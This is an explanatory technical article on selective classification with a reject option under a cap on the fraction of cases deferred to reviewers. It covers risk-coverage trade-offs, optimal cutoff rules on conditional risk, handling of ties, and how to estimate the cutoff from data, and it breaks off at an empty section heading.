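# Selective classification and deferral under a limit on the fraction of cases handed over

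## Background: answering, abstaining and deferring

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, is a branch of machine learning in which a model may decline to classify some inputs. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it labels every scan as showing a tumour or not. A selective classifier gives a label only where an error seems unlikely, and abstains elsewhere. A deferring system passes each unanswered case to a specified expert, usually a person or a stronger model, and the expert's mistakes count in the system's results.

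Experts have limited time, so the organisation that runs such a system often caps in advance the fraction of cases the system may hand over. Under this rate limit, whether the model should answer a case depends on how risky the other cases are. If each abstention instead carries a penalty, or if deferral carries none, the system can decide each case independently.

### The conditional risk of an answer

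Write x for the features of an input, such as the pixels of a scan, and y for its true class. The class probability p(y | x) is the probability that an input with features x belongs to class y. It usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, because two patients with near-identical scans can have different diagnoses. A loss function ℓ(y, ŷ) gives the cost of answering ŷ when the truth is y. For a classifier f, the conditional risk at x is the expected loss of its answer there:

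r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · ℓ(y, f(x))

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The conditional risk r(x) is then the probability that the answer is wrong, 1 − p(f(x) | x), and its average over all inputs is the ordinary error rate. If three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, choosing the first carries a conditional risk of 0.3 and choosing the second a risk of 0.8. The Bayes classifier always picks the answer with the lowest conditional risk, and no other classifier has a lower average loss. In practice, p(y | x) is unknown, and a trained network's class scores only estimate it. The definitions below do not depend on how good the estimates are.

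### Coverage, selective risk and joint error

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is a classifier and g is a selection function. The value g(x) is the probability that the classifier answers input x, so it always answers when g(x) = 1 and always abstains when g(x) = 0. Most systems in use need only those two values. They compute an uncertainty score for the input and abstain when the score exceeds a cutoff.

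Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the model answers:

φ = E[g(X)]

The abstention rate is 1 − φ. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs alone:

R = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) · g(X)] / φ

Without the division, the same quantity is the joint error, the probability that the model answers and is wrong, counted over all inputs:

J = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) · g(X)] = φ · R

A small invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose a model meets four groups of inputs and can tell them apart.

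| Group | Share of inputs | Model's error in the group | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| D | 10% | 45% | 4.5 points |
| All | 100% | 13.3% | 13.3 points |

Out of 1,000 cases, a model that answers everything gets 133 wrong. If it abstains on group D, it answers 900 cases and gets 88 of them wrong. Coverage is then 90%, joint error is 8.8%, and selective risk is 88/900, or 9.8%.

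For a patient who has already received an answer from the model, the relevant figure is 9.8%, the chance that this answer is wrong. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will receive a wrong answer from the model should use the 8.8%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It calls joint error "generalized risk" and recommends it for judging a system as a whole, because this measure covers cases the system has not yet accepted or rejected.

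The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Joint error never rises when the model abstains on more inputs, however badly it chooses them, but selective risk can. If the model abstains on A, its easiest group, joint error falls from 13.3% to 12.5% while selective risk rises to 20.8%, because the 600 inputs it still answers are harder. A low joint error therefore doesn't show that the model selects well unless the coverage is also known.

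A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cutoff moves. If the model in the example abstains on its riskiest groups first, selective risk falls from 13.3% at full coverage to 9.8% at 90%, 5.4% at 70% and 2.0% at 40%.

### What happens to the unanswered cases

None of these quantities reflects who handles an input after the model abstains. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, mentions that a human expert or a costlier classifier could take such cases, but treats their handling as outside the paper's scope. Abstention in the strict sense leaves this question open, which suits a system whose unanswered cases go to a slow but trustworthy procedure or are not handled at all.

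When a system can defer to an expert, its total error is the joint error plus the probability that it defers and the expert is wrong. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) models the human as a fixed predictor who may see different information from the model, such as a doctor who can question the patient. The system incurs a penalty whenever the human errs on a deferred case, and there may be an additional penalty for consulting the human. If the expert never errs, the total error equals the joint error, so deferring group D would leave the system at 8.8%. Real experts do err, sometimes on the same inputs that are hard for the model, so the best choice of cases to defer also depends on the expert's errors.

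A system can also combine the model's prediction with the human's. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) allows both deferral and combination, and its measure of coverage includes only the cases that the model classifies alone.

### Three ways to pose the problem

Lowering selective risk usually means lowering coverage, so someone has to decide how much coverage to give up for lower risk. The literature on abstention has three standard ways to make this choice.

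| Problem | Set in advance | Formal statement | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | cost d of each abstention | minimise d(1 − φ) + φR | cost-based model |
| Risk ceiling | highest tolerable selective risk r* | maximise φ subject to R ≤ r* | bounded-improvement model |
| Rate limit | largest abstention rate δ | minimise R subject to 1 − φ ≤ δ | bounded-abstention model |

Putting a price on abstention makes sense when each abstention incurs a fee, for instance when an outside laboratory charges a flat rate for each further test. The price and the cost of an error have to be in the same unit. If an error costs 1 and there are two classes, a price above 0.5 rules out abstention, because naming the likelier class is wrong at most half the time.

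Often the cost of abstaining can't be set relative to the cost of an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point to applications where the two costs come in different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine weighing the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot against that of a driving error. Even a defensible cost gives poor control over the reviewers' workload. Pietraszek's simulations showed that the assumed cost of abstaining had a large effect on how many cases the classifier left unanswered. The four groups show why. The model minimizes expected cost by abstaining wherever conditional risk exceeds the cost of abstaining. If that cost is 0.26, the model abstains only on D, a tenth of the inputs, but lowering it to 0.24 makes the model abstain on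 C as well, which triples the number of cases sent to reviewers.

A ceiling on selective risk fits a setting where somebody has already decided how reliable the answers must be. Pietraszek gives the example of a medical test that must bring misclassification cost down to a chosen value with as few abstentions as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for this problem takes a trained network and a desired error rate, and finds a cutoff that keeps errors within that rate with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the network answered about 79% of the test images under a 1% ceiling and about 96% under a 5% ceiling.

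The user of such a method controls the quality of the answers but must accept the resulting abstention rate. In the four-group example, a 5% ceiling requires the model to abstain on all of C and D and a fifth of B, 36% of inputs in total. If the reviewers can read only a tenth of the cases, this model cannot meet that ceiling.

Pietraszek derives the limit on the abstention rate from the reviewers' capacity. If cases arrive at a constant rate c and people can process them at a lower rate m, the largest sustainable abstention rate is m/c. A clinic that receives 1,000 scans a day and has staff to read 100 has a limit of 10%. The clinic pays the staff whether or not the model abstains, so abstentions within the limit add no cost, but no one is available to read scans beyond it. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, describe the same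 situation, in which nobody can set a precise penalty for abstaining and the bottleneck is the rate at which someone can process the abstained inputs.

Pietraszek minimises the cost per answered case under the limit, whereas Shekhar and colleagues minimise joint error. Since J = φR, both measures rank rules with the same coverage in the same order, so a rule that is best at 90% coverage by one measure is also best by the other.

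El-Yaniv and Wiener consider the question of which formulation is right ill-defined, because the answer depends on the application. They recommend working out the risk-coverage trade-off, which can be used to solve any of the three. Franc and colleagues later proved that the three problems share one form of optimal rule, a cutoff on conditional risk. The problems differ in how the cutoff is set, and under a rate limit it depends on the whole population of inputs.

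### Two meanings of "coverage constraint"

Papers express the rate limit either as a minimum on the fraction of cases the model answers or as a maximum on the fraction it hands over. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) requires coverage, the fraction answered, to be at least a target c. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) likewise defines target coverage as the minimum fraction of instances that the model must decide. In *Who Should Predict?*, "coverage constraint" instead means a cap on the percentage of cases that the system may defer to the human.

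A floor on coverage and a cap on deferrals are equivalent, because coverage is at least c exactly when the deferral rate is at most 1 − c. A 90% floor on answers therefore admits the same rules as a 10% cap on deferrals. The numbers can be misread, though, since a constraint of 0.2 is strict as a cap on deferrals but very lax as a floor on answers. Tightening the limit means lowering the cap or raising the floor. The name of the problem has also changed. The 2021 preprint by Franc and colleagues, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, uses "bounded-coverage" where the journal version uses "bounded-abstention".

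### Origins

The capped problem has been studied since the field began. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type or device noise. Chow first minimised an expected cost, with weights chosen in advance for each kind of outcome, and then, as an alternative, minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. Shekhar and colleagues credit this paper with the optimal rule for both versions, though the capped version relied on an unstated continuity assumption. Chow (1970) derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the optimal system.

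Most later theory studied the version with a penalty for each abstention. Pietraszek's 2005 paper returned to the version with a limit on the abstention rate and named it the bounded-abstention model. The model itself dates back to Chow's second criterion, though some accounts credit Pietraszek with it. Pietraszek's method is for two-class problems. It uses one model to rank inputs by how likely they are to be positive, then sets two thresholds on the ranking. The classifier labels inputs above both thresholds positive and inputs below both negative, and abstains on those in between. With a penalty per abstention, calculus gives the best pair of thresholds directly. Under a rate limit, Pietraszek found no general algebraic solution and searched for the pair numerically.

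In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the whole trade-off between risk and coverage. They objected that earlier work had shown isolated points that some method could reach, without establishing which combinations are possible. They began with the noise-free case, in which some classifier in the collection being considered labels every input correctly, and asked how much coverage a learner can guarantee if it must never err. For a finite collection, the best strategy is to answer only where all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. The abstention rate then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For an infinite collection, a learner may be unable to guarantee any coverage. With linear classifiers, for example, there are input distributions on which a learner that must never err has to abstain on everything.

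In 2019, Shekhar and colleagues described the rate-limited problem as relatively little studied. It has since become a common way to set up comparisons in deep learning. For example, Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets, and included only methods that aim at a coverage target set in advance.

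## The best rule when the abstention rate is capped

If the class probabilities and the distribution of inputs are both known, the rate-limited problem has an exact solution. The best system abstains on the inputs with the highest conditional risk until it reaches the limit, and labels the rest with the Bayes classifier. If many inputs have the same risk, the system can reach the limit after abstaining on only some of them, and it then answers the others.

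### Choosing the labels

The predicted labels can be chosen separately from which inputs to answer. If the selection function g is fixed, coverage is the same whatever the labels are. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible conditional risk at every answered input, so it also has the lowest average risk over those inputs. Franc and colleagues use this argument in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* to show that there is always an optimal rule that uses the Bayes classifier. Other classifiers can be just as good, since labels don't affect the risk on inputs where the model always abstains.

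Real classifiers fall short of the Bayes classifier. The results below hold for any fixed classifier f, as long as r(x) stands for the conditional risk of f's own answer. What remains is to choose g:

minimise E[r(X) · g(X)] subject to E[1 − g(X)] ≤ δ

The quantity on the left is the joint error J.

### The exchange argument

Suppose a rule answers some inputs with a risk of 0.45 and abstains on others with a risk of 0.25. If it swaps its treatment of 1% of all inputs from each set, the abstention rate stays the same and joint error falls by 0.2 percentage points. Selective risk also falls, because coverage has not changed. In general, swapping a share ε of answered inputs with risk r₁ for an equal share of abstained inputs with a lower risk r₂ reduces joint error by ε(r₁ − r₂). A rule that can be improved by such a swap is not optimal. The best rule therefore has a risk cutoff. Every input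 it answers has risk at or below the cutoff, and every input it abstains on has risk at or above it, except for sets of inputs with probability zero.

When inputs vary continuously, a single input has probability zero, so swapping two of them doesn't change the error or abstention rate. Shekhar and colleagues swap small neighbourhoods instead. Their proof is for two classes and assumes that the class probability varies continuously with x and that the density of inputs lies between two positive constants. Suppose a rule answers at x₁ and abstains at x₂, but x₁ is riskier. By continuity, every input in a small enough ball around x₁ is riskier than every input in a small enough ball around x₂. They shrink whichever ball has the larger probability until the two probabilities match, then abstain on the first ball and answer in the second. The new rule abstains as often as the old one and makes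 fewer errors, so the old rule was not optimal.

Swaps don't determine how much of the limit to use. Abstaining on more inputs cannot raise joint error, so using the whole limit never does harm there. But abstaining on more inputs can raise selective risk. The proof in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* takes a rule that uses less than the limit and makes it abstain on a random fraction of the inputs it was answering, with the same fraction at every level of risk. The mix of risk levels among the answered inputs stays the same, so selective risk does too. Coverage is now exactly 1 − δ, but the rule abstains on some safe inputs while answering riskier ones, so a swap lowers its selective risk unless all the answered inputs are equally risky. In that case, a rule that uses less of the limit may have the same selective risk.

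*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses a related argument but caps false positives and false negatives separately, among the inputs that a two-class classifier decides. For any classifier that meets both caps, the proof constructs a cutoff rule with the same coverage and no larger errors, so the best rule again takes the form of cutoffs. Here there are two, both on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an input favours one class over the other. The rule assigns one class below the lower cutoff and the other above the upper cutoff, and abstains in between.

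### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

The second derivation replaces the limit with a price. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price λ ≥ 0 to the constrained quantity and minimises the total:

L(g, λ) = E[r(X) · g(X)] + λ · (E[1 − g(X)] − δ) = E[(r(X) − λ) · g(X)] + λ(1 − δ)

The last term does not depend on g, and each input contributes separately to the expectation. The total is therefore smallest if the model answers wherever r(x) < λ and abstains wherever r(x) > λ. Where r(x) = λ, both choices give the same total. This is the rule for a fixed cost per abstention, with λ as the cost.

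Now suppose that for some λ, and some treatment of the ties, this rule abstains on exactly a fraction δ of inputs. Call it g\*, and write A(g) for the abstention rate of any rule g. Since g\* minimises J + λA over all rules,

J(g) − J(g\*) ≥ λ · (δ − A(g))

If g respects the limit, the right-hand side is zero or more, so g cannot have a lower joint error than g\*. The argument holds for any distribution of inputs. Shekhar and colleagues derive the same inequality in their proof for two classes.

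*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a more general version, modelled on the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical testing. Inputs are selected to maximise expected reward while keeping expected loss under a cap. If there are no ties, the best rule selects the inputs whose ratio of loss to reward is below a cutoff. The abstention problem is the special case where "selecting" an input means abstaining on it, the reward is the risk this removes, and the loss is one unit per abstention. The ratio is then 1/r(x), so the rule abstains on the riskiest inputs. The same result covers cases that take reviewers different amounts of time. If total reviewing time is capped, the system should rank cases by the risk removed per minute.

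The pointwise step also works with several constraints. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) applies it to selecting cases under a spending limit and a minimum number of selections. With multipliers λ for the spending limit and ν for the minimum, the optimal rule selects a case with value v and cost w if v − λw + ν is positive and leaves it out if it is negative. At exactly zero, selecting any fraction of the case is optimal. The paper's practical rule always selects such cases, so it meets the constraints only approximately.

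*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the multiplier method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but does not guarantee that it finds one for every problem. With a cap on the abstention rate, the method can fail to find a solution when there are ties.

### Formulas for the cutoff and the ties

For a limit δ, Franc and colleagues give the cutoff as

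β = inf { a : P(r(X) < a) ≥ 1 − δ }

This is a quantile of the conditional risk. Line up all inputs from safest to riskiest, walk along the line until a fraction 1 − δ is behind you, and read off the risk at that point. The optimal selection function is

- g\*(x) = 1 if r(x) < β
- g\*(x) = κ if r(x) = β
- g\*(x) = 0 if r(x) > β

with

κ = (1 − δ − P(r(X) < β)) / P(r(X) = β)

The numerator is the coverage still needed after the model answers every input below the cutoff, and the denominator is the share of inputs exactly at the cutoff. If that share is zero, the coverage is already right and κ has no effect.

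Optimality depends only on the total fraction of cases answered at the cutoff, not on which ones. They can be chosen at random, but a hospital could also sort the tied patients by record number and let the model answer the first half. Randomisation is necessary only when the system cannot tell the tied inputs apart.

For two classes, the rule can be written in terms of η(x), the probability that an input belongs to the positive class. The Bayes classifier's conditional risk is 1/2 − |η(x) − 1/2|, so the riskiest inputs are those with η(x) close to 1/2. Shekhar and colleagues define

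γ_δ = sup { γ > 0 : P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ γ) ≤ δ }

and abstain on inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| < γ_δ. In terms of risk, the cutoff is 1/2 − γ_δ. Let δ₁ be the probability that an input is strictly inside this band, and δ₂ the probability that it is inside or on the edge. If the model abstains on edge inputs with probability q, its total abstention rate is δ₁ + q(δ₂ − δ₁). Setting this equal to δ gives

q = (δ − δ₁) / (δ₂ − δ₁)

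The paper calls this ratio c₀, but its theorem swaps the two probabilities for ties. It has the classifier answer with probability c₀ and abstain with probability 1 − c₀, while the proof in the appendix requires it to abstain with probability c₀. This error can push the abstention rate over the limit, as the example below shows.

### A 20% limit in the four-group example

In the earlier example, groups A, B, C and D make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs, with error rates of 2%, 10%, 25% and 45%. Suppose reviewers can take 20% of the cases. Groups A and B together cover 70% of inputs, and adding C brings this to 90%. The required coverage of 80% is between these two figures, so β = 0.25 and κ = (0.80 − 0.70)/0.20 = 0.5. The model abstains on all of D and a random half of C.

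Out of 1,000 cases, the model answers 800 and gets 63 of them wrong: 8 from A, 30 from B and 25 from C. Joint error is 6.3% and selective risk is 63/800, or 7.9%.

With a 15% limit, the model should abstain on D and a quarter of C. If it uses the tie probabilities as printed in Shekhar and colleagues' theorem, it abstains on three quarters of C instead, for a total of 25%. At a 20% limit both probabilities are one half, so the slip makes no difference.

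Now suppose the model must treat all members of a group alike. Only three rules fit within the 20% limit. The last row of the table shows the randomised rule for comparison.

| Model abstains on | Abstention rate | Joint error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| D | 10% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| C | 20% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| D and half of C | 20% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Among the whole-group rules, abstaining on C gives the lowest joint error, because C accounts for 50 errors per 1,000 cases and D for 45. Abstaining on D gives the lowest selective risk, with 88 errors in 900 answers, against 83 in 800 when the model abstains on C. The 100 additional answers add only 5 errors, which lowers the average. The two measures are guaranteed to rank rules in the same order only when coverage is equal, and here it differs. If the model can abstain on only part of C, the best rule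 uses the full limit under either measure, and the two measures agree on the best rule.

Abstaining on C alone means answering D, the riskiest group, while withholding answers from a safer one. Abstaining on D instead of half of C would correct this, but the whole-group requirement forbids splitting C. No penalty per abstention leads to abstaining on C alone. Below a penalty of 0.45, abstaining on both C and D gives a lower total loss, and from 0.45 upwards, answering everything does. A search over penalties would therefore miss the whole-group rule with the lowest joint error. With many groups, finding the best combination within the limit can be computationally hard.

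The optimal rule needs no randomisation if conditional risk varies continuously across the population, because ties then have probability zero. But coarse scores produce large ties. Shekhar and colleagues' estimator divides the input space into cubes and assigns one value to each cube, which is one reason their method includes a random element.

### The shadow price of the limit

The cutoff also measures how much a looser limit would be worth. Let J\*(δ) be the lowest joint error under a limit δ, and let Q(u) be the level of conditional risk that a fraction u of inputs falls at or below. The best rule answers the safest 1 − δ of inputs, so

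J\*(δ) = ∫ Q(u) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1 − δ

Loosening the limit slightly removes the riskiest inputs still being answered, and their risk is β. The slope of J\* is therefore −β, and the shadow price, meaning the reduction in joint error per unit of extra abstention, equals the cutoff. In the four-group example:

| Current limit | Next abstention comes from | Errors avoided per extra abstention |
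|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | D | 0.45 |
| 10% to 30% | C | 0.25 |
| 30% to 60% | B | 0.10 |
| Above 60% | A | 0.02 |

If a clinic with a 20% limit can review four more cases a day, it will avoid about one more model error a day. Whether this improves the final outcome depends on the reviewers' own errors, which joint error doesn't count. The curve has a corner at a limit of exactly 10%, where allowing one more abstention avoids 0.25 errors and allowing one fewer adds 0.45.

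Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to compute the error rate directly from the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the idea to distinguishing quantum states, restates Chow's result that the slope of the error-reject curve equals the rejection threshold. The first rejections therefore reduce the error rate most, and later ones reduce it less.

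Chow's calculation is easy to reproduce. Let A(t) be the fraction of inputs with conditional risk above t, which is the abstention rate at a price of t. The system pays either the risk or the price at each input, whichever is smaller, and its expected total cost is the area under A from 0 to t. Subtracting the amount paid for abstentions leaves the joint error:

J = ∫ A(s) ds − t · A(t), with the integral taken from s = 0 to s = t

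At a price of 0.30 in the example, the area is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.118. Subtracting the price times the abstention rate, 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, leaves 0.088, the 8.8% joint error from abstaining on D. The calculation uses only the abstention rate at each price, without any correct labels. But it relies on accurate conditional risks. If a network's scores understate its risk, the calculated error will also be too low.

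### The same family of rules for a risk ceiling

With a ceiling r\* on selective risk, the aim is to answer as many inputs as possible. Answers with a risk below r\* create slack, and answers with a risk above r\* use it up. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule again goes through the inputs from safest to riskiest, and stops when the slack runs out. The risk at that point is the cutoff γ. If the slack runs out partway through a tie, the fraction of tied inputs answered is

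τ = E[(r\* − r(X)) · 1{r(X) < γ}] / ((γ − r\*) · P(r(X) = γ))

where 1{·} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a 5% ceiling in the four-group example, A creates slack of 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012. Answering all of B would use 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the model can answer only four fifths of B. The cutoff is 0.10, twice the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to the average answer and the cutoff to the riskiest one.

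All three problems thus lead to a Bayes classifier with a cutoff on conditional risk and a rule for ties.

| Problem | Cutoff | Share of ties answered | Example: model abstains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price d | d | Any | D, if d = 0.30 |
| Rate limit δ | β | κ | D and half of C, if δ = 20% |
| Risk ceiling r\* | γ | τ | D, C and a fifth of B, if r\* = 5% |

When each abstention carries a fixed penalty, a deterministic optimal rule always exists, because every way of handling ties gives the same expected loss. Under a limit on the abstention rate or a ceiling on risk, the optimal rule must also specify what fraction of tied cases to abstain on.

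### Dependence on the population

When the abstention rate is capped, the decision on each input depends partly on how many other inputs are riskier, whereas with a fixed penalty for each abstention, the day's first patient gets the same decision regardless of who comes later.

In the example, a penalty per abstention between 0.25 and 0.45 leads to 10% abstention, and one between 0.10 and 0.25 leads to 30%. At exactly 0.25, abstaining on none, half or all of C is equally good, so the abstention rate could be anything from 10% to 30%. Getting 20% therefore requires a separate instruction to abstain on half of C.

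Suppose the mix of patients changes so that A makes up 20% of cases, B 30%, C 20% and D 30%, while the error rate within each group stays the same. Group D alone now exceeds the 20% limit, so the model abstains on two thirds of D and answers all of C. It previously abstained on half of C, and C's size and error rate haven't changed, but the riskier cases in D now use up the whole limit.

| | Original mix | More patients in D |
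|---|---|---|
| **20% limit:** cutoff | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 20% |
| Joint error | 6.3% | 12.9% |
| **Price of 0.30:** cutoff | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 30% |
| Joint error | 8.8% | 8.4% |

The harder mix leads to more errors under the limit, whereas under a penalty for each abstention it triples the reviewers' caseload. A clinic that kept its old cutoff of 0.25 and still abstained on half of C would send 40% of cases for review, twice what its staff can handle.

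When the cap is on errors, the best threshold also generally depends on the population of problems. Chen and Li (2026) prove this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, which studies language models that solve mathematics problems within a fixed output length limit and then submit or withhold an answer. Their cap applies to wrong submissions as a share of all problems, which is the joint error. The threshold is on the probability of being correct, and it can change with the population even if that probability stays the same for each problem. Their method therefore resets the threshold for a new population, using labelled problems from it, without retraining the model. In one test on a harder set of problems, this reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8%, against a target of 6.5%.

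### How far a price and a limit are equivalent

Franc and colleagues call the three problems "equivalent in the sense that they lead to the same prediction strategy", and note that a parameter of one can be converted into a parameter of another. This is right for a fixed and known distribution, provided that ties are handled separately. Each limit then corresponds to a penalty per abstention equal to that limit's cutoff β. But the conversion requires the distribution of conditional risk over the population, and it has to be redone whenever that distribution changes. Shekhar and colleagues likewise note that the optimal classifiers coincide, but that a learner who faces a limit has to estimate the threshold from data.

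In another respect, a limit requires less information than a penalty for abstaining. Applying a penalty requires the value of r(x) in the same units as the penalty, while applying a limit requires only the order of the inputs by r(x) and a way to find the right quantile. Franc and colleagues call a score s *proper* if r(x) < r(x′) always implies s(x) < s(x′). Any proper score gives an optimal rule under a limit, even if its values look nothing like probabilities. Suppose an overconfident network's risk estimates are half the true values, so that D appears to have an error rate of 22.5%. With a penalty of 0.30, the system would never abstain, and joint error would rise from 8.8% to 13.3%. With a 20% limit, it would abstain on the same cases as before.

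A fixed penalty for abstaining and a limit on abstentions also respond differently to a better model. If a new model actually halves the error rate in every group, a penalty of 0.30 errors per abstention again leads to no abstention, this time correctly, and joint error is 6.65%. With a 20% limit, the model still hands over 200 cases in every 1,000, and joint error falls to 3.15%. The penalty gives the better outcome if the reviewers' time has other uses worth 0.30 errors per case, but it wastes their capacity if they are on duty anyway.

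An organisation can also combine a penalty d for each abstention with a limit. The multiplier for the limit is then added to the penalty, making the cutoff the larger of d and β. With a penalty of 0.30 and a limit of 20%, the model abstains only on D under the original mix of patients, and half the permitted abstentions go unused. After the mix changes, the limit binds and the cutoff rises to 0.45. An extra place in the review queue would then avoid 0.45 errors and add a penalty of 0.30, for a net gain of 0.15.

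## Setting the cutoff from data and keeping to the limit

To apply the best rule under a rate limit, a developer needs the conditional risk of each input and the level of risk that only a fraction δ of inputs exceed. The developer has to estimate both from data. The estimated cutoff will be slightly wrong, so the system may abstain more often than the limit allows. Methods differ in how they guard against this and in what they guarantee.

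### The plug-in method

The plug-in method estimates the two quantities separately and puts them into the formula for the optimal rule. The developer first trains a model on labelled data to estimate class probabilities p̂(y | x), which give each input an estimated risk r̂(x) = 1 − max p̂(y | x). They then compute r̂ for a second sample of m inputs and place the cutoff at the (1 − δ)-quantile of these scores. With 1,000 inputs and a 20% limit, the cutoff goes just above the 800th lowest score.

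The second sample needs no labels. Whether the model abstains depends only on the input x, so the abstention rate P(r̂(X) > cutoff) can be estimated by the fraction of scores above the cutoff. A hospital with 500 diagnosed scans and an archive of 50,000 undiagnosed ones can train on the diagnosed scans and use the archive to set the cutoff.

However, the inputs in the second sample must be new to the model. Networks tend to give higher confidence scores to their training inputs than to other inputs, so a cutoff set on training scores would be too high for new cases and would send more of them to reviewers than planned.

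The rate depends only on the scores, so poor probability estimates do not break the limit. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, tested this on artificial two-class problems, using 100 unlabelled inputs to set the cutoff. On one problem, where the target was to answer 80% of cases, a random forest trained on 100 labelled examples answered 81% on average, and a logistic regression trained on 1,000 answered 80%. But the forest was wrong on 21% of its answers and the regression on 17%, compared with 16% for a rule that used the true probabilities.

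Denis and Hebiri prove that the answered fraction approaches its target as the number of unlabelled inputs, m, grows, with an error of order 1/√m. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the typical error. The result is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee that the system will respect the limit at any given sample size. In their simulations, the answered fraction matched its target on average, but with 100 unlabelled inputs it typically varied by 3 to 6 percentage points around the target in single runs.

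The method also requires scores without ties. A decision tree gives the same probability to every input in a leaf, and the rule answers all inputs tied at the cutoff. With a tree in place of the other models, the system answered 90% of cases when the target was 80%, and 31% when the target was 10%. This error keeps abstentions under the cap but leaves much of the permitted reviewing unused. A rule that abstained on all the tied inputs would have exceeded the cap. Ties in the true probabilities did no harm as long as the estimated scores varied continuously.

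### Aiming below the limit

Shekhar and colleagues wanted a classifier that keeps its abstention rate within the limit with high probability at a finite sample size. They estimate the positive-class probability by dividing the input space into cubes and taking the fraction of positive examples in each. The fractions are noisy if the cubes are small, but large cubes average over inputs with different probabilities, so the method uses the data to choose the cube size at each point. It then sets the cutoff so that the abstention rate on the unlabelled sample is at most δ − a_m, where the slack a_m allows for sampling error.

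If ties leave the rate well below this target, the classifier also abstains at random on some inputs in a band next to the cutoff. The main text's formula for this random fraction does not subtract the share of inputs on which the classifier already abstains. The proof does, and an implementation should too, because otherwise the total abstention rate can exceed the limit.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions about the data:

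- Few inputs have class probabilities very close to the cutoff, so small estimation errors misplace few inputs.
- There are nevertheless some inputs near the cutoff, so a small error in the rate can't hide a large error in the cutoff. The theorem doesn't list this assumption, but its proof uses it.
- The class probability changes gradually from one input to nearby ones.
- Every region of the input space has at least a minimum density of inputs, so that each cube receives training examples.

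With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, both large enough, the classifier then respects the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/m − 2/n. In the same event, its joint error exceeds that of the optimal rule by at most

5a_m + 4C₀ · (5b_n)^(1+ρ)

The first term accounts for the error added by leaving part of the limit unused. The classifier may leave up to 5a_m unused, and each unused abstention adds error equal to the shadow price of the limit. With two classes that price is at most 0.5, so a first term of 2.5a_m would be enough.

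The second term comes from inputs on the wrong side of a cutoff. Let b_n be the largest error in the estimated class probability. Under the first assumption, at most a fraction C₀t^ρ of inputs lie within t of a cutoff on the class probability. A misplaced input adds at most 5b_n to the error, and at most a fraction C₀(5b_n)^ρ of inputs are close enough to a cutoff to be misplaced. The product of these two bounds appears four times because there is a cutoff on each side of one half, and the classifier can wrongly answer or wrongly abstain at each.

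Let s, between 0 and 1, describe how smoothly the class probability varies, where 1 is the smoothest, and let D be the number of input features. Up to logarithmic factors, b_n shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+D)). Suppose s and ρ both equal 1. With two features, the second term falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many labels. With ten features, it falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

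Shekhar and colleagues also give a lower bound on the worst-case excess error of any method. The denominator of its exponent is printed as 2D + s, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2s + D, the denominator in their upper bound. The proof comes from a companion paper, *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019), where the denominator is 2s + D. With ten features, the bound as misprinted would fall only as n^(−2/21), so with enough labels it would exceed the error the method achieves. The two theorems make different assumptions about the density of inputs, but these are unlikely to explain the conflict, because the misprinted bound would also exceed the companion paper's upper bound without the minimum density, which is of order n^(−2/13) in this example. With 2s + D the exponents match, which supports the claim that the method is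 near-optimal.

The companion paper studies learners that choose which inputs to have labelled. Labels are most useful near the cutoff, but under a rate limit the learner doesn't know in advance where the cutoff is. It has to narrow down the cutoff and the class probabilities together, using unlabelled inputs for the cutoff. In the two-feature example, choosing inputs this way can make the excess error fall almost as fast as n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) when the labelled examples are a random sample.

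### How large the margin has to be

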